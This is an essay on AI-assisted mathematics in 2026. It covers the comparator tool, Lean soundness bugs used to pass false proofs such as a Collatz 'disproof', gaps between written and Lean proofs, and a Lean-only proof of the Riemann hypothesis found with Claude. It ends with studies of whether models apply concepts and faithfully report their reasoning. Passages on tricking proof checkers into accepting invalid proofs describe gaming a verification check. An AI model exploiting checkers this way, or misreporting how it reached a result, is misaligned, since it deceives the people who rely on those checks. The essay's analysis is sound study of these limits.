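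For such proofs, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A trusted person first writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement without a proof. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox and confirms that its statement and all the definitions behind it match the challenge exactly, which prevents a submitter from quietly redefining a symbol to make the theorem easier. It also checks for forbidden axioms and can pass the proof to several independently written kernels.

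Comparator cannot check whether the challenge states what people think it states. The challenge file OpenAI provided for the paper on Lech's conjecture contains Corollary 5.4, so a pass would establish that corollary without settling the conjecture.

The security company Trail of Bits showed that an invalid proof can get a blue tick. Its paper *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as checked. The proof exploits a fault in how Lean cuts up strings of text, which the company found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The kernel was not at fault.

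#### Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

A fault in the kernel is more serious. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the kernel accepts a proof of one false statement, someone can get it to accept a proof of any statement. Lean's developers fixed two such faults, known as soundness bugs, in July 2026.

Patrick Hulin found one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) plays down its importance because a malicious program that could use it already had more direct ways to cheat, and because comparator was not affected.

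The other bug got past comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof contained no "sorry" but relied on a gap in how the kernel checked a certain kind of user-defined data type. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the account of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers released a fix an hour later.

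An independent checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda did not have the kernel's bug. Kumar had written a proof that exploited both that bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Two independent programs are unlikely to make the same accidental mistake about the same proof, but running both protects less against somebody who is looking for a proof that fools them.

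Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle. Both July bugs were fixed more than two months before OpenAI's release. Formal proofs are also easier to recheck than refereed ones. Once a faulty kernel is repaired, anyone can run the old proofs through it again, whereas a journal that discovered a careless referee would have to find new referees to reread everything.

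Lean's logic could itself be inconsistent, in which case even a perfect kernel would accept contradictions. Lean uses type theory, whereas most mathematicians learn set theory as the foundation of their subject. Hales reassures them by citing a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, which shows how to translate standard set theory into a type theory like Lean's, and a version of that type theory back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also be a contradiction in the enlarged set theory, and would undermine far more than Lean. Hales's argument supports only the logic, so the independent kernels are still useful as a check on the program that implements it.

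### A false factorisation and a valid Lean proof

A formal proof may pass all four of Buzzard's tests without anyone having checked the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, demonstrate this with a piece of school algebra. The theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra this argument for it:

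- the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)²;
- both factors are nonnegative when x is at least −1;
- so their product is nonnegative too.

The factorisation is false. Multiplying out (x − 1)(x + 1)² gives x³ + x² − x − 1, which equals −1 at x = 0, whereas the original polynomial equals 1 there. The next line is also false, because x − 1 is negative whenever x is less than 1.

The correct factorisation takes x² out of the first two terms, giving x²(x − 1) − (x − 1). This equals (x² − 1)(x − 1), or (x − 1)²(x + 1). A square is never negative, and x + 1 is not negative when x is at least −1, so the theorem is true.

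Bastounis and colleagues asked the model to write their argument as a Lean proof that compiles. The model instead returned a valid proof that used the correct factors. Lean accepted this proof but did not check the written argument, which used the false factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)². Someone who had only the written argument and was told that "the proof compiles in Lean" would conclude that this factorization was right.

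A faithful version of a false step cannot compile, so the model could only refuse the request or repair the argument. A mathematician asked to formalise a colleague's proof would probably repair it too. The example therefore shows a limit on what the model's output can certify more than a defect in the model.

The model's Lean proof can also differ from the written proof when the written proof is correct. Another of their examples concerns a symmetric table of numbers A, in which the entry aᵢⱼ in row i and column j always equals aⱼᵢ. The claim is that the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. The written proof changes coordinates so that all the entries off the diagonal become zero. The model's Lean proof skips this step and expands the sum into the products aᵢⱼaⱼᵢ, each of which is a square by symmetry. Both proofs are valid, but Lean checked only the model's.

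### Navier–Stokes: four derivatives or five?

The main case that Bastounis and colleagues examine is an AI result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether it can "blow up", with some quantity growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that blow-up can occur, with a written version and a Lean version.

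Hales specifies that it settled blow-up with forcing, where an outside force acts on the fluid throughout. The institute's official description of the problem allows a counterexample with a smooth outside force, but a blow-up of this kind does not by itself establish that blow-up can occur without an outside force.

Bastounis and colleagues found that parts of the written proof and the Lean code do not correspond. Their clearest example is a lemma about a function F that has an average value of zero and is defined on a square whose opposite edges are joined. Let N be the derivative in the direction (√2 − 1, 1), so that N⁻¹F is the function whose derivative in that direction is F. The written lemma bounds N⁻¹F and its first m derivatives in terms of F and its first m + 4 derivatives. The corresponding Lean theorem uses F and its first m + 5 derivatives.

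To see where the four comes from, think of F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). The larger the size of k, written |k|, the more rapidly the wave oscillates. Each wave has a strength, and three things affect how strong it is in the final answer:

- Undoing N divides the strength by a multiple of (√2 − 1)k₁ + k₂. This is never zero apart from k = (0, 0), because √2 is irrational, but it can be as small as about 1/|k|. The division can therefore strengthen a wave by a factor of about |k|.
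- Taking m derivatives strengthens it by a factor of up to about |k|ᵐ.
- If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the original strengths are at most about 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.

Multiplying these together leaves at most about 1/|k|³ for each wave. The number of waves with |k| close to r is roughly proportional to r, so together they contribute about r × 1/r³, or 1/r². Adding 1/r² over all r gives a finite total, which is the bound. With only m + 3 derivatives, the contributions would be about 1/r and their sum would be infinite, so this method needs at least four extra derivatives. The Lean proof estimates the sum slightly differently, using one more derivative than necessary and getting contributions of about 1/r³.

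The Lean theorem is weaker because it assumes more about F to reach the same kind of conclusion, so Lean did not check the four-derivative estimate. This does not affect the final result. F is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order, so a fifth is always available. The complete Lean proof also compiles, so the estimates in it are strong enough. The calculation above supports the written lemma, so the mismatch is not a sign of an error.

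A more serious mismatch comes towards the end, where the written proof has to show that two solutions of the equations are the same. To do this, it bounds a quantity involving the difference in pressure between them. The written bound depends only on the size of the difference in velocity, while the Lean bound also depends on how rapidly that difference varies from place to place. There is no easy way to get from one bound to the other. The written proof also cites a published theorem about certain operations on functions, which the Lean proof avoids by taking a longer route that needs only an easier special case.

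Bastounis and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to help look for such differences. They told it which lemma or bound worried them, and it described each of these two differences in just over three minutes. They also examined both in detail themselves. They did not compare the whole proof with the code, so two examples don't show how much of the written argument has a counterpart there.

#### Two claims to keep apart

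One claim is that the theorem is established. The mismatches do not affect this claim, because the Lean proof does not rely on the written one. In the post *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven formalisation experts (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) see little doubt that OpenAI's solution is correct, although they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible.

The Lean code gives much less support to the other claim, that the written argument is established. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that the argument needs the same scrutiny from referees as any other proof, though they do not say it is wrong. Their conclusion is compatible with OpenAI's own description of the code, which refers to formalisations of "the results presented in" its papers and not of the proofs.

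The difference matters to anyone who wants to use the paper for more than its main theorem, or to learn why a flow can blow up. Mathematicians often borrow a lemma from the middle of a long proof, and anyone who borrowed the four-derivative estimate would be using a step that the Lean code does not contain. The problem extends beyond Navier–Stokes. Avigad and colleagues say that many of the written and formal versions in the October release differ "in subtle or significant ways", and that most of the written ones are impenetrable.

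### Is faithful translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case, a task they call "harder than any computational problem". Their proof is sound, but it rules out less than that phrase implies.

They imagine a textbook that lists polynomials with whole-number coefficients, each in a variable n and some further variables. For a given polynomial, the author defines n* as the smallest n for which no natural-number values of the other variables make the polynomial zero. The author sets r = 1/(n* + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The remark is trivial if r exists, but r exists only if n* does.

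The polynomial x + y − n has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0. No n qualifies, so neither n* nor r exists. A careless translation into Lean still compiles, because Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean then takes n* to be 0 and r to be 1, and accepts that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1, even though the textbook definition gives r no value here.

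If there are at least nine further variables, no algorithm can decide in general whether n* exists. This follows from the solution of Hilbert's tenth problem, which established in 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every such equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. Even a device that could always answer that question would not be enough. It could test n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until it found n*, but if n* did not exist, it would never stop. Bastounis and colleagues then complicate the definitions to get harder and harder problems, without limit, which is where the slogan comes from.

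The result assumes a translator that must always answer, either with a faithful translation or with a declaration that none exists, and must never be wrong. It does not apply to a translator that can answer "I cannot tell whether this number exists". Bastounis and colleagues accept this when they describe the design of trustworthy translators as an open problem and promise further work on it. People have no method for deciding all these cases either.

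It is also debatable whether the difficulty is one of translation. A translator can put "the present King of France is bald" into German without finding out whether France has a king. Similarly, the textbook's remark could be translated into Lean as the statement that there is a smallest n with the required property and that the resulting r satisfies the identity. This statement has a clear meaning whether or not such an n exists. If none exists, the statement is false and Lean will accept no proof of it. Bastounis and colleagues would presumably reply that the textbook's remark means nothing if r does not exist, and so has no faithful translation. On that view, a translator has to settle a mathematical question before starting, and the impossibility follows from the definition of "faithful".

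In practice, authors normally prove that the things they define exist, or choose cases where this is obvious, and a translator can translate that proof with the rest of the text. Computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. The theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible text, but it doesn't show how often a translator will make mistakes on real ones.

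Results on real texts are mixed, but they improved quickly during 2026. In May, researchers at Meta announced that they had formalised large parts of 26 textbooks in about 500,000 lines of Lean. They relied mainly on other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. The project counted 56% of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, could not find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Quanta Magazine reports that independent experts were satisfied in November with Axiom's formalisations, which include a huge algebraic geometry textbook and the classification of finite simple groups.

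Axiom's work on the classification also suggests how formalisation could test written arguments as well as theorems. The company reported 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. A system can report such errors only if it records where its formal proof has to depart from the text. For the false factorisation, it would have to record that the squared factor should be x − 1, not x + 1.

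## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof that is checked but not yet explained

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code. The Navier–Stokes proof had a written version, which diverged from the code, but this one had none. Within a day the Lean community had confirmed the theorem, although nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument.

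### The hypothesis

Near a large number x, about one whole number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If each number were prime by chance with probability 1/ln x, we could calculate an expected count of primes up to n. The Riemann hypothesis, as Aaronson (2026) states it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, is that the true count differs from this expected count by no more than about √n, the usual size of a statistical error. Up to a million, the expected count is 78,627 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 129, while √n is 1,000.

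Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis differently in 1859, in terms of his zeta function. This is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., extended to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6, ... and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all of these other zeros have real part exactly 1/2. Each one with real part b adds a wave to the error in the prime count, and the wave grows roughly like nᵇ. OpenAI's October theorem, which excluded real parts above 7/8, therefore limits the error to about n^(7/8). For n = 10¹⁶, that limit is about 100 trillion, compared with 279 trillion primes up to n. The Riemann hypothesis lowers it to about 100 million.

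### What Alpöge released, and who did what

Maier reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that volunteers who unpacked the code counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and found no comments. At one minute per theorem or lemma, reading them all would take one person almost seven years of full-time work.

The accompanying four-page note describes the mathematics only in fragments. Alpöge presents the argument as a development of Stepanov's method, which proves an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method sets a tight limit on the number of solutions to an equation by using a polynomial that has a root repeated many times at every solution. Repetition lowers the number of different roots a polynomial can have. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, but at most 10 different ones if each is repeated ten times,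 as 3 is in (x − 3)¹⁰.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this multiplicity. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as writing that he combined two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the corresponding case for whole numbers. That led the pair to chains of theta lifts, operations that turn a highly symmetric function on one space into another on a different space. Each lift was meant to represent one unit of multiplicity. Claude proposed the length of the chain, √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, and Alpöge expects this one line to astonish other mathematicians. He adds that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

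This is one participant's account of a hectic six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November, and he admits that he has not mastered large parts of the argument. If his account is roughly right, Claude contributed central ideas as well as routine work. But an expert who had been working with Claude for months chose the direction, so the proof is not evidence that Claude would have found it alone. According to Torres's summary, *Quanta Magazine* contrasts this way of working with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

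Alpöge also wrote that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages and that he thought it would be inappropriate to post it. He recalled that its first theorem opened by observing that a number other than 1/2 must be either greater or less than 1/2. A few days later he called the page count a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that most of it is unnecessary. 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that he apologised and said the result was unaffected.

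Claude can write papers. Anthropic reports that when Claude found an earlier, weaker result about the zeta function, it volunteered to write one and recommended that a human number theorist check the findings. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied how the work related to known results. The lack of a paper this time probably has more to do with the length of the argument and the hurry to announce it.

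### What the Lean community certified

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, answers yes to the first three of Buzzard's four questions and no to the last, which is whether the proof exploits a bug.

The first answer depends on a formal statement of the hypothesis that predates the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this statement for Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it before the proof existed. Alpöge's code proves that statement. A model wrote the proof, but people wrote the definitions that determine what it proves. This is much better than the situation with the classification of finite simple groups, where an AI system wrote the definitions too.

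Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof file. The community wrote a short file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and two tools, comparator and con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Several checkers then accepted the export, including Lean's own kernel and programs that other people had written in other programming languages. Two of them, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided set theory is consistent. This is a stronger safeguard than independence alone, because in July Lean's kernel and an independent checker had both accepted the same false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture.

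Some of the slowest runs, including part of the official comparator check, were unfinished on the morning of 22 November, according to Maier, but no check had rejected the proof. By then comparator had finished checking another result, Robin's inequality, which someone had derived by combining Alpöge's theorem with existing Lean code. The inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. It states that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than about 1.781 × n × ln(ln n). For 10,080, they add up to 39,312, and the limit is about 39,878. Readers can understand this inequality without knowing the zeta function, so the derivation also helps guard against a mistake in the definition of zeta.

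The communities' certificate names only the original hypothesis. The code also contains four theorems on the generalised hypothesis, which makes the corresponding claim for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of zeta used to study primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 13, 23, 33. Maier reports that all five theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the generalised version has strong support too. However, mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for a claim about much broader families of functions, which the code does not cover. Alpöge expects to extend the method further.

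### A proof by sixteen divisions

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard's description of the outcome: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A small example that the philosopher Marc Lange has discussed shows what Buzzard might mean by "why".

Sixteen six-digit numbers can be made on a calculator keypad by typing the three digits of a row, column or diagonal in either direction, then typing them again in reverse. The bottom row gives 123321, for example, and a diagonal gives 159951. All sixteen are multiples of 37. Dividing each one by 37 proves this, but the pattern still looks like a coincidence.

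The digits in each line are equally spaced, so they have the form a, a + d, a + 2d. Writing them forwards and then backwards gives

111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221 × (91a + 10d),

and 1,221 is 3 × 11 × 37. Both arguments are valid, but the second gives a reader at least three things that the divisions do not:

- **The key idea.** The keypad hardly matters. What the sixteen numbers have in common is equal spacing.
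- **The role of the condition.** Without equal spacing the result can fail. The digits 1, 2, 4 give 124421, which is not a multiple of 37.
- **A method that transfers.** The digits 2, 3, 4 are not in a line on the keypad, but 234432 must be a multiple of 37, and of 3 and 11 as well.

Philosophers disagree about which of these makes a proof explanatory. Mark Steiner argued in 1978 that an explanatory proof depends on a property that characterises the thing in question, so that varying the property produces related theorems. Philip Kitcher argued that proofs explain by unifying, which means using a few patterns of argument to cover many results. Lange emphasises that a good explanation traces a striking feature of the result to something the cases share. Here the striking feature is that all sixteen numbers behave alike. A proof can satisfy one of these accounts without satisfying another.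 For example, it might unify a large area by a method so general that it hides what is special about any one theorem. But in the keypad case, the algebra is explanatory by all three accounts and the sixteen divisions by none.

For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had only the equivalent of the sixteen divisions on 20 November, along with some hints about theta lifts. They could not tell which of the 819,000 lemmas contained the new ideas. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, regards identifying the new ideas as part of the minimum that anyone who proves a theorem owes the field. She was criticising OpenAI's October papers, but her complaint applies at least as well to code without comments. It applies less to Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, with its 29,500 intermediate theorems, because people had understood a proof of that theorem for decades.

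### Does anyone need the explanation?

William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal for his work in geometry, argued in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, that the job of mathematicians is to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of it. He drew on his early career, when he proved many results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a form that few people could absorb. Within a few years others were leaving the subject, and some were warning students that Thurston was cleaning it out, though he thought it still had interesting questions. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces he put much more effort into giving others the background and methods, and the field grew.

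In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results from most to least "digested". The first, a proof that an idealised frictionless fluid can blow up with no outside force, has a readable paper. The second makes the same claim for the Navier–Stokes equations. Its paper is technically readable and its strategy is clear, but it still needs proper professional writing. The third, the Riemann proof, is available only in Lean.

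Alpöge worked on all three, and all three have Lean proofs. Once the checks are complete, they may be equally certain but differ greatly in how well people understand them. A formal check does not make a proof better understood.

In the lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao says that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to a proof and more for the work that follows, such as exposition and refereeing. The last stage of that work is "canonicalization", when a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that "motivated explanations" should earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. In September, Tao (2026) had also warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could spoil it as a source of further advances. Thurston's experience with foliations is a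 precedent for this worry, although mathematicians can now ask models for help, which his readers could not.

Aaronson thinks certification and explanation meet different needs. On the day of the announcement, before the community had finished checking the proof, he bet that it would stand. He noted that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. But he expected mathematicians to be satisfied only when they could reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thought would probably take years.

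For some purposes, though, certification is enough. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, according to Maier, and it is now a theorem. Anyone can use those results without opening the Lean files, as the derivation of Robin's inequality shows. Certification is also enough for people mainly interested in what AI can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development whom Mowshowitz quotes, treats the proof as a warning sign because he expects the methods behind it to generalise to anything "you can definitely test". An elegant exposition would not strengthen or weaken that inference.

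This theorem probably has an explanation, though some truths might have only long proofs. Alpöge thinks that his argument contains a great deal of padding, and the first simplifications appeared within two weeks. An explanation would also be useful, because a certificate lets people rely on the theorem but doesn't help them understand the method, which they need if they want to prove the hypothesis for broader families of functions.

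### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians had a version of this argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer for much of their proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ.

Appel and Haken's proof starts by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest of them. This map cannot contain a country with only three neighbours. If it did, one could remove that country, colour the smaller map that remains with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours do not use. Appel and Haken listed nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements of countries. They showed that any smallest five-colour map must contain at least one of these arrangements, and used a computer to confirm that none can occur in such a map. So there is no smallest five-colour map, and therefore no map needs five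 colours.

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought this came from a wish to understand it and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. Some did have doubts, because no referee could check the cases by hand. A new proof in 1997 reduced the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof that a program could check from end to end. That left hardly any room for doubt, but the proof still relied on a long list of cases, and no one had found an idea that could replace them.

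In November 2026 readers could trust the whole Riemann proof but did not know its strategy, whereas in 1976 readers knew the strategy of Appel and Haken's proof and had to trust the computer for the cases. The Riemann proof probably also leaves readers more to find. Appel and Haken's computer repeated the same kind of check, so a person who has followed one case has a fair idea of them all. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta*, Torres reports, that he thinks the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* maps the fields that the proof touches, using automatic analysis of text and Lean code, though Zador warns that he is not a mathematician. Such a map could help an expert decide where to start reading, but it cannot show whether the argument has to pass through those fields, or why.

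### The first expositions

Mathematicians quickly began working to understand the proof. On 1 December, Jack Thorne spoke about it to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) appeared the next day, building on a simplification by Sernau and an exposition by Rubinstein.

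Holtz's derivation starts from a weighted sum over inert primes, which stay prime in a larger number system. If one allows the square root of −1, for instance, 3 is inert but 5 is not, because it splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). A zeta zero with real part above 1/2 would produce a pole, a point where a function becomes infinite, in a certain transform of the sum. Holtz samples the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and shows that this loses no such pole. Holtz also uses a quadratic large sieve to obtain a version of the sum in which the pole from a supposed zero does not cancel out. The hypothesis then follows from a one-sided bound on an average of the sampled values.

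Holtz's outline makes the purpose of each step clear, which the Lean code does not. It is not yet a complete proof for humans. Holtz acknowledges that the paper does not derive one arithmetic bound, and readers who want to know why the hypothesis is true will also want to know why that bound holds. Even so, an outline after twelve days suggests that Aaronson's estimate of "years" may be too pessimistic, at least for a specialist's understanding of the main ideas.

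Claude Fable 5.2 also wrote about the proof in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn Lab, 2026), an illustrated website it produced for Casey Dunn of Yale. Most of the site's eight chapters introduce the zeta function and the primes to lay readers, and one covers the proof. The site introduces the hypothesis clearly, but that doesn't show whether a number theorist could learn the method from Claude.

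### How to test an explanation

A reader's feeling of having understood is weak evidence of understanding, since a smooth account can produce that feeling without conveying much. The keypad example suggests that the ability to judge new cases is better evidence. Someone who has grasped the algebra can say at once that 234432 is a multiple of 37 and that there is no reason to expect the same of 124421, while someone who has only seen the sixteen divisions has to divide again.

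A test for the Riemann proof could work in the same way. Number theorists who had not studied the proof would receive either an exposition or the Lean code with a list of its main lemmas. Both groups would have the same amount of time and no AI help, and would then try to prove a variant that the exposition's writers had not seen. Other experts would mark the attempts without knowing which material each person had read. If the exposition's readers did no better than the other group, the exposition would have failed as an explanation.

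The readers should also be tested on a case where the method ought to fail. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn studied a function that has a symmetry much like zeta's but does not obey the Riemann hypothesis, because some of its zeros lie off the line. Unlike zeta, it cannot be written as a product with one factor for each prime. Any valid proof of the hypothesis must therefore use a property that zeta has and this function lacks. A reader who understands Alpöge's argument should be able to point to the step that fails for this function.

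Readers would be hard to find, because few people have the background and the best of them are already studying the proof. With a dozen in each group, the study would detect only a large difference. The variant would also have to be chosen carefully, since readers could prove one too close to the original by copying, and nobody could prove one too far from it. A cheaper version would use models as the readers. One copy of a model would get the exposition and another would not. Both would try to prove the variant in Lean, and the researchers would compare their success rates and costs. That could show that the exposition contains usable mathematics, but not that people can absorb it. The model would also have to predate the proof's release, or it might have learned the argument in training.

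An exposition by Claude could pass all of these tests without describing how Claude arrived at the proof. Mathematicians who want to use the method have little reason to care, but an accurate account is very important to anyone who wants to judge a model's reasoning from the reasons it gives.

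## Tests of whether models understand and report their own reasoning

Someone who asks a model to explain an answer may want an explanation of the subject, a justification of the conclusion, or a report of how the model reached it.

Someone can explain a concept and justify an answer but still misreport how they reached it. For example, a pupil might reduce 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes. He may correctly explain that simplifying a fraction means dividing the top and bottom by a common factor. He may also fully justify his answer by pointing out that 16 goes into 16 once and into 64 four times. But if he says this is how he got the answer, his report is false. A faithful explanation names what actually produced the conclusion, so he would have to say that he struck out the sixes, even though that doesn't justify the answer.

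The referees of First Proof graded justifications and did not need to know how a system had found its proof. Other researchers have tested whether models understand the concepts they explain and whether they report their own reasoning faithfully.

### Defining a concept and then using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. They first explained why exams work for people. An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions, but that is enough because people misunderstand concepts in only a few regular ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

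Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each relevant piece of text 1 if the interpretation counts it as valid and 0 if not. The correct interpretation is f*. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on all of them must be f*. If models can misunderstand in ways that people do not, a model can agree with f* on the whole keystone and still differ from it elsewhere. They call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of legend.

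Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, first each defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then gave each model three kinds of task on the concepts it had defined correctly.

| Task | What the model had to do | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether an example fits the concept | about 27% |
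| Generate | Write an example that meets extra conditions | 40% |
| Edit | Change an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 40% |

The paper doubles the classification error rate so that guessing scores 1, which gives the figure of 0.55. It does not double the other two figures.

In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to supply the last word of the third line in a four-line ABAB poem. The first line ended in "out", the second in "frost" and the fourth in "lost". GPT-4o chose "soft", though a word like "about" would have rhymed. Asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

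To measure how common such contradictions were, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then judge their own work in a separate query. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier answers in about 32% of cases, compared with about 2% for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Despite this consistency, R1 often used the concepts incorrectly, getting 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong.

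#### Is the gap peculiar to models?

Mancoridis and colleagues wrote that no human would give the combination of answers in the rhyme example, but they did not give the tasks to people, which is the study's main weakness. A forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply. The experiment shows that a correct definition is a poor guide to whether these models can use a concept, but without a human error rate it does not show that people are much better.

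Some tasks also required skills beyond understanding the concept. A model that miscounts syllables will write bad haiku even if it knows the rules. In game theory, a prompt could ask for a payoff table with no repeated numbers and a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing). Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generation task in game theory, whereas Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when writing examples of psychological biases.

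A prompt could require a symmetric game in which every number in the table was different, counting both players' payoffs together. No such game exists, because in a symmetric game each player gets what the other would get if they swapped moves, so every payoff appears at least twice. This affects at most seven of the 224 generated examples, but it is the same kind of mistake as the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking".

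A longer exam would have been a better guide to whether a model understands a concept. In a simulation, Mancoridis and colleagues required a model to classify four examples correctly as well as define the concept. The share of passes after which the model also got ten further questions right more than doubled, from 19% to 40%. They call the gain modest, and most passes were still misleading.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, question the assumption that understanding is a single thing that a model has or lacks. They argue that a model's output comes from many mechanisms of uneven quality working in parallel, and that others may outweigh the sound ones. On this view, GPT-4o could contain a good mechanism for judging rhymes that did not control its choice of "soft". We can usually infer that a person who can explain something can also do it, because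 people's abilities tend to go together. This inference fails for models to the extent that their abilities are not linked in the same way.

#### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 2025 test with models from late 2026. In the closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, judge their own output. The models agreed with themselves about 19 times in 20 when they had written a valid example of a concept, and about five times in six when they had written a deliberately invalid one.

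Models did much worse when they had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then solve it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13, which is within the margin of error of guessing. The test does not show whether the rewriting or the solving went wrong. A model's agreement with itself is also not a sign that it is right. On medical cases, the more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes physicians had identified.

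The gap between stating knowledge and using it also varies greatly with the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what somebody knows with how well they predict or judge what that person does. For example, a model may recognise that a shopper cannot know the food in a sealed tin is spoiled, yet predict that she will complain instead of paying. On one benchmark, a Llama model got 99.4% of the recognition questions right but only 27.5% of the applied ones. On a second benchmark, no model's gap exceeded 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model did better on the applied questions.

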